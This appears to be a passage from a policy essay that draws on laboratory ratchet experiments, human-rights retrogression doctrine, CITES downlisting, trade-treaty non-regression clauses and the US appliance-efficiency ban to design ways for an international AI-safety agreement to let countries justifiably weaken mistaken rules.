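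Letting people take contributions back can also do harm. In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016), groups building up a lasting public good accumulated less when members could withdraw contributions. So the problem with ratchets in the newer games seems to be the combination of irreversible pledges, large steps and few chances to respond. Treaty drafters could shorten the review rounds and ask for smaller additions, but many countries already miss a deadline that comes only every five years.

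### A minimum that applies to everyone

If players start low because they fear giving alone, a shared minimum might help. In *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) had each of the four players propose a minimum contribution before the first round. The lowest proposal became the minimum for the whole group, and from the second round on, nobody could give less than they had before.

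When this minimum is binding, a player has no reason to propose less than 90 tokens, the best level for the group. If another player proposes less, that lower figure applies, and the player loses nothing by having proposed 90. If nobody does, everyone has to give 90, and the player gains from the others' contributions.

Groups with a binding minimum had an average cooperation rate of 49 percent, compared with 25 percent for groups with the ratchet alone. They also cooperated more than groups with neither rule, which averaged about 38 percent, but that difference was only weakly significant. When the minimum was only recommended, cooperation averaged about 34 percent, which wasn't significantly higher than with the ratchet alone.

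The recommendation worked about as well as the binding minimum in the first two of five games. Then some players began giving less than the recommended minimum, and for each one who did, the group's minimum in the next game fell by about 8 points on average. Most of this response came from players who had complied at the beginning.

These results are not fully independent of the earlier experiment, because only 236 of the 464 participants analysed were new. The others came from Gallier and Sturm's free groups and their groups with the weaker ratchet. In the new sessions, which included only nine free groups and ten with a ratchet alone, the ratchet effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. There were also only 22 groups with a binding minimum and 18 with a recommendation.

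Alt and colleagues doubt that sovereign states would accept a binding minimum. For AI, a further difficulty is that countries differ so much. The argument for proposing a high minimum assumes that all players have the same costs and benefits, as they did in the experiment. A country with no frontier developers could propose strict testing of frontier models and give up almost nothing, while a country with several might propose very little. Because the lowest proposal sets the minimum, everyone would then be bound by a weak rule.

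### Pledges that players could lower

People also make weak pledges when they are free to lower them later. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025), 371 participants in Singapore played in groups of three, and each chose how much to produce. Producing more earned a player more money, but the group's total output raised every member's risk of a disaster that wiped out their earnings for the round. In some groups, players made new pledges to limit production every three rounds and could make them weaker than the last. Most players joined these agreements and kept their promises, but they promised so little that production didn't fall. Fines for breaking a pledge didn't reduce production either, since a player could avoid them by pledging less.

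In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) studied whether review by other players makes pledges more ambitious. They had 195 students play in groups of five. Each player had 5 chips worth 10 cents each and 15 chips worth a euro each. Every chip a player contributed paid 5 cents to everyone in the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every player lost 20 euros. Each chip beyond 50 cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points. Beyond that threshold, contributing a one-euro chip was worth 2.25 euros to the group but only 45 cents to the player who gave it up.

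The groups first agreed on a target, and then each player made a non-binding pledge and contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another, at different points in the game. Grading increased targets and pledges more than it increased contributions. The largest rise in contributions was 19 percent, when the grading came at the end, and it was of borderline statistical significance. That rise would have cut the average chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. With grading at the end, players also gave worse grades to those who had pledged more but contributed the same amount. This is another reason to pledge cautiously, even without a no-backsliding rule.

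Two further experiments reached different conclusions about pledge and review. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, found that pledge and review did not improve cooperation, and neither did starting with easier tasks. Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, found that it raised efficiency, but in their game pledges took effect only if the whole group approved them. A player who made a generous pledge could therefore refuse to go ahead if the others offered too little.

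### Students, governments and mistaken rules

Because the experimenters assigned people to groups with different rules, the ratchet very likely caused the lower first contributions made under it. The experiments are weaker evidence of how much governments would hold back. The players were mostly students playing for about ten euros, and they had no voters or ministries to answer to. They also couldn't leave, and the software rejected any contribution below the minimum. Countries are less constrained. Alt and colleagues note that more than half of the updated climate pledges around the 2021 Glasgow conference failed the Paris Agreement's progression requirement. A government that expects to be able to do the same has less reason to start low.

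Some evidence suggests that governments are cautious too. *Commitment ambiguity and ambition in climate pledges*, an analysis of all pledges under the Paris Agreement, found that ambiguous pledges were less ambitious than precise ones. It attributes this to governments that are unsure what they can deliver and fear the political consequences of falling short. Democracies were more cautious than autocracies. The finding is a correlation, and it concerns the fear of missing a target rather than of being unable to lower it. A ratchet would presumably make the fear of missing a target worse.

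The bigger gap between these experiments and AI policy is that players in the ratchet games know that contributing helps. Gallier and Sturm's participants even had a payoff table. Some of the games without a ratchet do involve uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg's players didn't know exactly how many chips would prevent the catastrophe, and Lippert and Tremewan varied whether players were uncertain about the value of future payoffs. An expensive chip could be wasted in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, because it returned only 25 cents to the group if the total stayed at 50 or below, but an extra chip never made the catastrophe more likely. In Gallier and Sturm's game and the later ratchet experiments, the rule couldn't lock in a mistake of this kind, because giving more always helped the group up to the best level, and average contributions stayed well below that level.

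In the laboratory, a low first pledge is a loss to the group. But if a safety rule might turn out to be useless or harmful, starting small also limits the damage from being stuck with it. As the two-period example showed, a strict ratchet can make even a sensible government decline an uncertain rule altogether. The ratchet experiments can't separate such caution from free riding, because their players had no reason to doubt the value of the pot.

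An experiment on mistaken rules would need a pot that might destroy tokens instead of multiplying them, and players would learn which after a round or two. Some groups could then lower their contributions freely, some only after giving a reason that other players accepted, and some not at all. Free riders would need to be able to give false reasons, or the test would be too easy. No published experiment appears to have combined these features.

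## International law on when a weaker rule can be justified

The bodies that oversee human rights, environmental and trade treaties have long dealt with governments that want to weaken a protection, sometimes for good reasons. Some of these treaties allow a government to argue that the change is justified, while under others its reasons make almost no difference.

### Human rights: the government has to prove its case

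The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, covers rights such as health, housing, education and social security. Few countries can secure all of these at once, so each party promises to realise them progressively, using the maximum of its available resources. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a body of experts, monitors the treaty and publishes "general comments" interpreting it. Paragraph 9 of *CESCR General Comment No. 3* (1990) requires "the most careful consideration" of any "deliberately retrogressive measures". The state must justify them by reference to all the rights in the treaty and the full use of its resources.

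A state may therefore weaken a protection, but it must do more than say that money is short. For example, it might close a hospital to keep primary schools open if it could show that it had no other money to use.

The committee gave more detail in a 2007 comment on social security, which *Socio-economic rights during economic crises* (Warwick, 2016) calls the fullest statement of the doctrine. The state bears the burden of proof. The committee looks at whether the state had a reasonable justification, examined the alternatives thoroughly and gave the affected groups a real say. It also considers whether the change discriminates, does lasting harm or leaves anyone without an essential minimum, and whether somebody independent reviewed it.

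In May 2012, when many governments were cutting their budgets after the financial crisis, the committee's chair sent the parties a letter with a shorter list of conditions. A policy that lowers protection must be temporary, covering "only the period of crisis". It must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that any other policy, or doing nothing, would be worse for the treaty's rights. It must not discriminate, and the government must do everything possible to keep the burden from falling disproportionately on disadvantaged people. The government must also identify the minimum core of each right and protect it at all times.

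Warwick considers this a weaker standard. The letter no longer mentions independent review or the participation of affected groups. States already had to avoid discrimination and protect the core of each right, so only the other two conditions are specific to retrogression. The letter also creates something close to an emergency regime without defining an emergency or stating who declares one, when it ends, or who reviews the measures afterwards. The letter isn't binding, but the committee had cited or echoed it in its findings on 10 of the 54 states it had examined since.

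The meaning of "proportionate" is also uncertain. Read literally, the letter requires a state to choose the policy that does the least damage to the treaty's rights. Warwick thinks the committee more likely meant that states should weigh those rights against economic needs, but doubts that anyone can measure the two on the same scale.

Another reason the letter fits AI rules badly is that it is about crises, when a government may have to suspend a good programme and restore it later. A mistaken rule, such as a useless safety test, won't become useful when the crisis ends, so suspending it temporarily only postpones the decision to drop it.

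The committee has also made little use of its doctrine. In *Unwinding retrogression*, Warwick (2019) counts only nine mentions of it in the committee's findings on individual countries during the five years after the financial crisis, when austerity was severely harming these rights. Warwick also counts nine versions of the doctrine in the committee's work, and blames its limited use on confusion about what it covers and how to prove a breach.

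Part of the confusion is about whether retrogression means a weaker law or a worse result. If a government repeals a law that guarantees social housing, a lawyer can see the step backwards by reading the bill. If the law stays the same but demand outgrows the supply of housing, people still lose protection, but proving it takes data on what happened and why. The invented country would be in the second situation if it resubmitted its outdated AI pledge unchanged.

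### A court that looks at practice

Hungary's Constitutional Court has reviewed weakened environmental laws for almost thirty years. Katalin Sulyok, legal adviser to the country's ombudsman for future generations, describes the court's two-step test in *Commentary on Strasbourg Principle no. 32 (iv)*, which she wrote in 2023 for GNHRE, a network of environmental-rights scholars.

The court first compares the old law with the new one to see whether protection has become less effective in practice. A reform fails this comparison if officials still have the power to intervene on paper but would find it much harder to use. If protection has fallen, the court considers whether the change serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Only competing human rights and constitutional goals count as legitimate, so cutting red tape does not qualify.

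The court has often ruled against the government. In 2018 it stopped an amendment that threatened underground water supplies by letting households drill wells without a permit, and it quashed a decree exempting a Formula 1 racetrack from noise limits. In 2020 it struck down changes to the Forest Act that had reduced officials' power to restrict logging in private forests. The principle also covers organisation and procedure, so the legislature can't get around it by keeping an environmental standard but weakening the agency that enforces it. A similar rule for AI would apply if a government kept its testing requirement but took away its inspectors' right to enter a developer's premises.

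This approach should also make it fairly easy to drop a rule that never worked. Removing such a rule takes away no actual protection, so the government would pass at the first step and would not need to show necessity. It would still have to convince the court that the rule had never worked.

### When a danger turns out not to exist

The French environmental lawyer Michel Prieur has led the campaign to make non-regression a general principle of environmental law. His paper *Non-regression in environmental law* begins with the usual objection that one parliament should be able to undo what another has done. A draft French declaration of rights from 1793 stated that a generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. Prieur uses the same principle against the objection, arguing that people who weaken environmental law today subject their descendants to a more degraded environment. He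 adds that governments rarely admit to weakening these laws and prefer to talk about simplification or economic necessity.

In late 2011, soon after the European Parliament had endorsed the principle, the American law professor James Huffman attacked it in an article for the Hoover Institution as a "one-way regulatory ratchet" that would make existing rules permanent whether or not they had achieved anything. He remarked that anybody would like their favourite laws to be exempt from repeal. He argued that a rule that once made sense can become counterproductive, and that a rule that costs more than it is worth makes no sense at all.

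Prieur's article, published the following year, doesn't mention Huffman but contains a reply. Prieur denies wanting to freeze environmental law. A government could lift the ban on a pollutant once somebody had shown it was harmless, and could take a species off a protected list once it was no longer endangered. The new rule would still have to contribute to protection and must not increase pollution or the loss of species. To prove this, the government would add a special chapter to the bill's impact study, based on indicators of the state of the environment.

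The reply answers only part of the objection. Prieur's exception covers a rule against a danger that doesn't exist, and it should also cover a rule that does nothing about a real danger, because dropping it makes nothing worse. But the exception doesn't cover a rule that works but costs far too much, because repealing it would do at least a little environmental harm. That rule would have to stay, so Huffman's complaint still applies to it.

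Under the human rights tests, a government can defend a weaker rule by pointing to harm the existing rule does, but only harm to other rights or, in Hungary, to constitutional goals. That limit seems sensible for AI too. A government could argue that a testing requirement was keeping a useful medical system from patients, but not that it was lowering a developer's share price.

### How CITES moves a species to a weaker list

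Prieur's example of the protected list comes from CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species. Its Appendix I covers species threatened with extinction, and Appendix II mainly covers species that could become threatened if nobody controlled the trade in them. The parties have written detailed rules for moving a species from the strict list to the weaker one. The 2013 version, *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*, sets out roughly the following process.

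1. A country submits a proposal with a supporting statement based on the best information available. The countries where the species lives have a right to comment, as do all the other parties. If the proposing country has opted out of the species' current listing, it must agree to give up its opt-out within 90 days of the change.
2. The data have to show that the species no longer meets any of the biological criteria for Appendix I. These concern small wild populations, restricted ranges and marked declines. As a rough guide, a marked decline leaves a population at between 5 and 30 percent of its historical level, depending on the species.
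3. The proposal normally has to satisfy one of three safeguards. There may be no demand for the species, and no risk that the move will stimulate trade in others on the strict list. Or the countries concerned may manage the species and police the trade well enough to satisfy the conference of the parties. Otherwise the proposal has to include an export quota or similar limit, with effective enforcement.
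4. The conference decides. If the members are unsure about the state of the species or the effect of trade, they must act in the interest of conservation and choose measures proportionate to the risk.
5. The parties monitor the effect of trade. They cannot take the species off the lists altogether until they have done this for at least two intervals between conferences, or about six years.
6. If a country breaks the conditions of its quota and the secretariat can't resolve the matter, a standing committee can recommend that all parties suspend trade with that country in listed species. It can also ask for a proposal to put the population back on Appendix I. A quota with an end date drops to zero on that date unless the conference has set a new one.

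The parties have used a special version of this process for a listing that was probably too strict in places. In 1989 they moved the African elephant to Appendix I. CITES's *Consideration of proposals for the transfer of African elephant populations* acknowledges that the populations in some countries may not have met the criteria. At the same conference, the parties adopted a mechanism for considering proposals to move certain populations back. The drafters of an AI agreement could similarly adopt a broad rule quickly and include a process for narrowing it in the same text.

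Because the criteria are public, opponents can argue about whether a species meets them. Before the 2025 conference, four African governments proposed taking the giraffe populations of eight southern African countries off Appendix II. The campaign group IFAW urged the parties to refuse, arguing that giraffes still met the criteria for listing. Countries also disagree about the criteria themselves, including whether costs should count. According to a proposal to the 2022 CITES conference, the criteria had no link to the treaty's work on rural livelihoods. The same proposal records that the previous conference had rejected China's proposed amendments.

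### Clauses under which reasons hardly matter

Many trade and investment agreements also forbid countries to weaken their environmental laws. *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*, by Mitchell and Munro, counts 158 states that have accepted such a clause in at least one investment agreement and 109 in at least one trade agreement. The model was the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1992. Americans feared that factories would move to Mexico for its weaker environmental rules, much as AI negotiators now fear that competition will push safety standards down. The original clause said that countries "should" not weaken their laws to attract investment. The clause that replaced it in 2018 uses "shall", and a country that breaks it can face economic countermeasures.

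Although their wording differs, the clauses require a complainant to show that a state weakened an environmental law by waiving or departing from it, and that it did so to encourage investment or trade. In most clauses, "encourage" is broad enough to cover any change that makes the country more attractive to investors. The clauses usually make no exception for a state that had a good reason, although a few agreements apply the clause only if the state's sole intention was to gain a competitive advantage.

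The Czech Republic's solar subsidies show how a no-backsliding clause can penalise a government for correcting an honest mistake. In 2005 the government designed a subsidy scheme on the assumption that solar power would supply 15 gigawatt-hours of electricity by 2010. The price of panels then collapsed, and solar power supplied 616 gigawatt-hours in 2010 and 2,182 in 2011. Consumers' bills rose dramatically, and the government cut the subsidies. Although it had far exceeded its original goal, the cut could still count as backsliding because it weakened an environmental law, and a typical clause uses the law itself as the benchmark.

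Australia expressed its 2020 renewable energy target both as 20 percent of all electricity and as 41,000 gigawatt-hours. Forecasters had overestimated demand, so the government cut the gigawatt-hour target to 33,000 and kept the percentage target. Whether that was a regression depends on which target is used to judge it. An AI agreement with a compute threshold would face the same problem, because the threshold is also a proxy.

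As of January 2023, when Mitchell and Munro wrote, nobody had brought a claim directly under one of these clauses, although the European Union was reportedly considering one over British sewage rules. However, tribunals had decided more than two dozen cases that foreign investors brought against Spain, Italy and the Czech Republic over weakened renewable energy schemes. The investors relied on a separate promise of fair and equitable treatment. Several tribunals accepted that a government had acted reasonably, for instance to deal with a crisis in its public finances. Mitchell and Munro argue that a non-regression clause could deprive governments of that defence and increase the compensation they owe.

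If an AI agreement let companies sue in this way, a firm whose business was running the invented country's old biology tests might demand compensation when the country dropped the tests because they were useless.

A country can also use a non-regression clause to defend an existing rule against a legal challenge. When the European Union challenged Ukraine's ban on timber exports, Ukraine argued that switching to a less restrictive measure would break the non-regression clause in their agreement. The arbitrators accepted that the clause could be relevant but decided this part of the case on other grounds.

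In United Nations talks on a general environmental pact, New Zealand and Canada warned that a no-backsliding clause might lead countries to set lower standards at home so they would stay free to change them later. They were predicting the ratchet effect seen in the laboratory experiments, where students played for ten euros. The two governments may have had other reasons to oppose the clause, but their warning is still useful evidence that the concern extends beyond the laboratory.

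Mitchell and Munro see a possible role for non-regression clauses in treaties that let each country choose its own commitments, because the clauses could make each country more confident that the others will keep theirs. But they want drafters to spell out when a country may weaken a rule.

### A justified-retrogression procedure

A justified-retrogression procedure is an escape clause that allows a weaker rule if its proposer meets a specified burden of proof. The human rights and CITES rules contain most of what an AI version would need.

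Both put the burden on the government that wants the weaker rule. The two-period example from earlier suggests why this is wise. When a wrong decision could do permanent harm, a review body that is too easy to persuade can be worse than none. The body in that example granted 80 percent of warranted requests and 20 percent of unwarranted ones, which made the second period worth 5.94. If a heavier burden of proof cut those rates to 50 and 5 percent, the second period would be worth almost the same, about 5.93. But if dropping a good rule also did lasting damage of 30, the second period would be worth 3.84 with the more lenient body and 5.4 with the stricter one, compared with 5.2 under a strict ratchet with no review.

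The agreement should state in advance what anyone proposing a weaker rule has to prove, as CITES does with its criteria and American water law with its list of exceptions. A country might have to show that the existing rule doesn't reduce the danger, that the danger has gone, or that the rule does more harm to people's health, safety or other rights than it prevents. It should also have to show that no smaller change would solve the problem. Reviewers need to be able to check the evidence themselves, because much of it will come from developers who want the rule removed.

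Choosing who decides is harder. The UN committee can criticise a state but has little power to stop it. Hungary's court can block a law before it takes effect, but countries racing one another to build AI are unlikely to give an international court that power. CITES leaves the decision to a conference of governments, but in an AI agreement those governments would be rivals. To keep a competitor burdened, they might refuse its reasonable request, or, more probably, they might approve one another's bad requests because they all want relief from the rules. A technical panel could decide instead, with governments able to overturn its decision only by a large majority.

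Some duties should remain whatever the panel decides, like the minimum core in human rights law. For AI, these might include reporting serious incidents, telling the authorities about the largest training runs, and keeping the ability to shut a model down. Reporting should remain because without it the parties could not find out that relaxing a rule had been a mistake.

How long a relaxation lasts should depend on the reason for it. If a country needs relief during an emergency, the old rule should return automatically on a fixed date, just as an expired CITES quota drops to zero. If the rule was a mistake, the country should be able to drop it for good after a period of monitoring. The six years that CITES requires would be too long because, at the rate assumed earlier, the computation needed to train a dangerous model would fall by a factor of 64 in that time. An AI agreement could instead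 end the monitoring after developers release a certain number of new models.

### The invented country applies

The hypothetical country can lower its compute threshold and add its trial with non-experts without permission, but it needs the panel's permission to drop the old biology tests.

Suppose a country submits the scores its developers reported for their last forty models. All forty models answered nearly every question correctly, and no score ever led officials to delay a release. The panel reruns the tests on a few of the models and gets the same results. This is strong evidence that the tests are no longer useful for the models the pledge now covers.

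The panel would still have to consider smaller changes. Lowering the threshold will bring in some less capable models, and a few may do badly on the questions. Low scores are still informative, so the panel might let the country drop the questions for its most capable models but keep them as a cheap first check on the rest. A model that failed the questions could then skip the expensive trial.

The country might also ask to exempt very large weather models from reporting. The panel could follow the example of the CITES quota and grant a limited exemption for models trained only on weather data. Developers would still have to send a short notice of each run, and would lose the exemption if they used it for anything else.

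A new government then asks to abandon the trial because it takes three months and developers abroad don't have to do it. The request should fail on these grounds, because the danger remains, the trial detects it, and lost sales are not a competing right. If the government showed instead that the delay was keeping a valuable diagnostic system from hospitals, the panel would have to take the request seriously. The panel would be comparing fairly certain benefits to patients with a small chance of a catastrophe, and Warwick doubts anyone can make that sort of comparison. It could at least ask whether a shorter trial, or early access for hospitals only, would be enough.

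The hardest request for the panel would be one based on national security. A government that believes it is losing a military race will call that an emergency, and it may leave the agreement if the panel refuses.

### How governments could abuse or give up on the procedure

A military race is a particularly bad fit for an emergency exception because such a race has no obvious end. Under rules as vague as those in the 2012 letter, a government could declare an emergency on its own authority and extend it for years. The agreement would need to define an emergency, limit renewals and require a review afterwards.

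Developers can also create the evidence for weakening a rule. If they train their models on the questions in a safety test, every model will pass, and they can then argue that the test is useless. The panel should find out why a test stopped working before letting a country drop it, and in this case it might require new questions.

Pressure to weaken a rule will sometimes come from another country. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (2016) warned governments that they would violate the treaty by accepting a loan whose conditions force them into unjustifiable retrogression. A powerful trading partner could make similar demands about AI rules, and an agreement could state that such demands do not justify weakening the rules. A government can also avoid the procedure by leaving its pledge unchanged but not enforcing it, so reviewers should examine enforcement as well as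 the text, as Hungary's court does.

The opposite danger is that no country can get through the procedure. A chemist may be able to prove that a pollutant is harmless, but it is much harder to prove that an advanced AI model will never help someone cause a disaster. CITES directs its parties to favour protection when they are unsure, and countries judging AI would nearly always be unsure. A panel that took the same approach and demanded near-certainty would reject almost every request, and governments would go back to making weak pledges or start ignoring the rule.

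The agreement could avoid this by requiring stronger evidence for relaxations that are harder to reverse. Moderate evidence should be enough to let a developer skip a test on a model it keeps on its own servers, because officials can order the test the following week. Permission to publish a model's weights should require much stronger evidence, because nobody can reverse the publication.

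## Two American laws that forbid weakening a standard

Two American laws that took effect about six weeks apart in early 1987 forbid officials to weaken certain standards. One covers the energy efficiency of appliances and has almost no exceptions. The other covers the pollution limits in permits for factories and sewage plants, and lists the circumstances in which officials may relax a limit. Their almost forty years in force offer a rare chance to compare a strict no-backsliding rule with one that allows exceptions.

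### The appliance ban

Under 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), the Secretary of Energy "may not prescribe any amended standard which increases the maximum allowable energy use" or "decreases the minimum required energy efficiency" of a covered product. The same sentence forbids raising the limits on water use for showerheads, faucets, toilets and urinals. The provision makes no exception for a standard that proves useless or too expensive. The closest thing to an exception is a separate 1977 law that lets the Department of Energy excuse an individual manufacturer from a standard that causes it special hardship.

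de Laski (2025), who directs a campaign group called the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, told Congress that the 1987 clause makes regulation more predictable and protects manufacturers' investments. Some manufacturers seem to agree. When the Department proposed in July 2026 to make new standards harder to set, they welcomed the idea but said it should not apply "retroactively to standards already finalized", as Walton (2026), in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*, reported. A company that has already rebuilt its production line may lose sales if cheaper, less efficient models come back.

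The law also requires the Department to review each standard about every six years, but because of the ban, the Department can then only tighten the standard or leave it unchanged. Members of the public can petition for a stricter standard but not for a weaker one. The Department therefore has no procedure for asking whether a standard was a mistake.

The Department has fallen behind even on these one-sided reviews. It says a revision typically takes at least three years, and in 2021 it was late with 33 of them, covering roughly half its standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026). AHAM (2026), the appliance makers' trade association, complains that the law updates standards merely because time has passed.

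### The Energy Department's way round

In May 2025 the Department of Energy announced plans to eliminate or reduce 47 regulations. The plans included 24 actions on energy and water standards. The Department now called many of these standards economically unjustified, although it had found them justified when it adopted them. It proposed returning most dehumidifiers to their 2012 limits, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOE Proposes Rescission of Conservation Standards for Several Covered Products* (2025). The Department's *Energy Conservation Program* (2025) proposed removing the standards for battery chargers altogether.

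To get around the ban, the Department argued that the ban protects only the limits Congress wrote into the law, so officials may undo any stricter limits they added later. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE Announces New Wave of Energy Efficiency Rollbacks* (2025) reports that the Department also argued that rescinding a standard does not count as prescribing an amended one. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) lists two more arguments: that the ban covers only products Congress named, and that it does not cover certain limits on water use.

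In Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025), the Berkeley law professor Dan Farber rejects the claim that the ban on weakening standards protects only the limits Congress set itself. The ban applies to every covered product, including those the Department added, for which Congress never set a limit. The next paragraph of the law uses "maximum" for the Department's standards too, and requires new or amended standards to improve efficiency. Anyone who petitions for an amended standard must show that it would save a significant amount of energy, which suggests that "amended" means "stricter". And if Congress had wanted to protect only its own limits, it could have said so.

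The main precedent, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham*, also goes against the Department. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration published a stricter standard for central air conditioners, and the Bush administration replaced it with a weaker one before manufacturers had to comply. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the ban on weakening a standard applies from publication. This stops a new government from dropping a standard its predecessor published. But it also means that a standard is locked in before anyone has used it, so officials can't run a trial before committing.

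The Department has a better case on water, because a ban on weakening standards may not protect limits that it had no power to set. In *Louisiana v. Department of Energy*, another appeals court found no sign that Congress had ever let the Department limit the water used by dishwashers and washing machines.

States and cities have been preparing to sue, according to Mondaq's *Coalition of US States and Cities Lays Groundwork for Legal Challenge*. So far they have had little to challenge, because the Department does not appear to have completed any of its 2025 proposals to lower an efficiency limit. It issued two of the 24 actions as final rules from the start. One ended the program's coverage of a group of gas products that includes decorative fireplaces and patio heaters. The other repealed the definition of "showerhead", which matters because a fixture with several nozzles can use more water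 if each nozzle counts separately. The Department of Energy (2026) completed another rule in April 2026 that removes some reporting duties for power supplies but does not change their efficiency limits.

The ban has probably slowed the Department, although staff shortages or other priorities could also explain the delay. The showerhead repeal shows a gap that an AI agreement might also have. A country forbidden to weaken its testing rules for "frontier models" could redefine the term so that fewer models counted.

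### Congress and the courts

The ban restricts the Secretary of Energy, but Congress can override it at any time. In 2025 Congress revoked revised standards for tankless gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigerators, all three of which the Department had completed around the end of President Biden's term. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities in both houses cancel a recent regulation if the president agrees. The Act also bars the Department from issuing a substantially similar rule without new permission from Congress. The Department therefore still may not weaken the standards for these products on its own, but it now faces an obstacle to strengthening them.

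A government can also stop defending a standard in court. In 2023 the Department set standards for home furnaces and commercial water heaters that only condensing models can meet. These models capture heat from exhaust gases that older designs send up the chimney, and they often need new vents. Gas associations sued under a different clause, which forbids standards that take certain product features off the market. An appeals court upheld the standards 2–1 in November 2025.

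The Trump administration then changed sides, and in April 2026 its solicitor general, the government's lawyer at the Supreme Court, agreed with the gas associations that the Department had misread the law. On 8 June the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) set aside the earlier ruling in *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* and told the appeals court to reconsider the case "in light of the position asserted by the Solicitor General", giving no other reason. *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards* (Neustater, Welling and Mann, 2026) explains that the standards remain in force while the appeals court reconsiders. But the Department may delay the furnace standard from 2028 to 2030, according to Contracting Business' *Supreme Court Vacates Ruling on 95% Furnace Efficiency Standard*.

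The order shows a way to avoid the ban on weakening, though it did not interpret the ban. If a court throws out a standard, the previous one returns and the Secretary has not "prescribed" anything. A country with an AI pledge could avoid its pledge the same way, by inviting a friendly company to sue and then conceding the case. Reviewers would have to ask whether the government had seriously tried to defend its rule.

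In August 2026 another court set aside the Department's 2024 standards for stoves and cooktops. The Department had used a fast-track procedure meant for rules with broad support. The court held in *State of Mississippi v. Department of Energy* (Oldham, 2026) that the Department should have withdrawn the rule once several states raised reasonable objections.

Republicans also want to change the law itself. H.R. 4626, which the House passed in February 2026, would let people petition to remove a standard and would abolish the six-year reviews. Two years after issuing a standard, the Department would have to check its original analysis and revoke the standard if it was not technologically feasible or economically justified. Senator Mike Lee introduced a separate bill on 6 August that, according to E&E News' *Lee introduces bill to rewrite energy efficiency rules* (2026), would make new or stricter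 standards much harder to issue. Neither bill appears to have become law.

The Congressional Research Service set out several options on 26 August without recommending any. One would keep the six-year reviews but let the Department remove a standard as well as tighten it. After removing one, the Department would return to the previous standard that had passed the economic test. This would correct the bias in the reviews, though a hostile administration could also use it to remove good standards.

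### Has the ban preserved any mistakes?

The stove standards may be a mistake of the "too costly" kind. The Department estimated in 2024 that they would save Americans about $1.6 billion on utility bills over 30 years. A gas industry group calculated from the Department's analysis that each buyer would save $3.09 over the 14.5-year life of a stove, or about 21 cents a year. Both figures can be right because Americans buy so many stoves. But with a saving that small, a slight increase in breakdowns would make buyers worse off. The states argued that the more complicated power supplies required by the rule would break down more often, and the Department replied that surveys showed no such pattern. The court set the standards aside before manufacturers had to comply, so the ban did not preserve them.

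The Appliance Standards Awareness Project estimates that households replacing an inefficient furnace save an average of $350 over the new furnace's life, and notes that major manufacturers supported the standard. Contractors object that some homeowners will face heavy installation costs. The average saving can be positive even if those homeowners lose money. If four buyers in five saved $700 each and the fifth lost $1,050, the average would still be $350. Whether the standard would then be a mistake depends on how much weight one gives the fifth buyer's loss, and more data would not settle that.

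Industrial pumps are a clearer example of a wrong forecast. In 2016 the Department estimated that the strictest option would save 0.38 quads of energy over 30 years. A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or about 1 percent of what the United States uses in a year. In 2021 the Department cut the estimate by about a third, to 0.25 quads. But the estimate covered only one option, and a standard that saves less than expected can still be worth having.

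Many standards do save little energy. The Congressional Research Service examined 26 that the Department revised between 2013 and 2017, and found that 14 would not have met a minimum saving of 0.3 quads over 30 years. Those 14 accounted for only 8 percent of the energy saved by all 26. Some may still have been worthwhile, because a standard that saves little energy can also cost little. The program as a whole appears to save a lot of money. SEEC (2026), a coalition of House members who support the program, says it cut Americans' utility bills by nearly $105 billion in 2024.

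None of these cases proves that the ban has locked in a serious mistake. It may have preserved some marginal standards, but the Department has had little reason to look for them. Before adopting a standard, the Department must also find that it is technologically feasible and, after weighing seven factors, that its benefits exceed its burdens. An AI agreement that copied the ban without this screening would probably preserve more mistakes.

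### How wrong are cost forecasts?

A government that wants to weaken a rule will often argue that it costs too much, and a review panel would have to decide how far to trust the figures. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later findings for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. It counted a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25 percent of the later figure. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. For the other 11, the forecast was either accurate or couldn't be judged from the evidence.

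This seems to support keeping a rule when industry complains about its cost. But Harrington and colleagues also looked at cost per unit, such as the cost of fitting one factory with a filter. For ordinary environmental and workplace rules, forecasters underestimated unit costs about as often as they overestimated them. They consistently overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which leave companies free to find cheaper methods.

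Total costs were often lower than predicted because the rules had less effect than expected. Suppose officials expect 100 factories to fit filters at $1 million each, but only 60 do. The rule costs $60 million instead of $100 million, but it also removes much less pollution. A low total cost can therefore be a sign that a rule isn't working.

*Validating Regulatory Analysis* (Office of Management and Budget, 2005) compared costs with benefits for 47 American rules. The original forecasts had overstated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 rules, understated it for 14, and been about right for 11. Neither collection of rules was a random sample, since researchers could use only rules that somebody had gone back to check. Still, a panel told only that "industry always exaggerates" would be poorly informed.

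For appliances, the forecasts seem to have been too high. Nadel and de Laski (2013) examined nine standards in *Appliance Standards: Comparing Predicted and Observed Prices*. The Department had expected manufacturers' prices to rise by an average of $148, but after adjusting for inflation they fell by an average of $12. Nadel and de Laski both work for groups that support the standards, and prices might have fallen further without the standards. Still, the result fits Farber's argument that a ban on weakening encourages manufacturers to look for cheaper ways to comply, since they can't lobby for a lower standard.

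### The water law's exceptions

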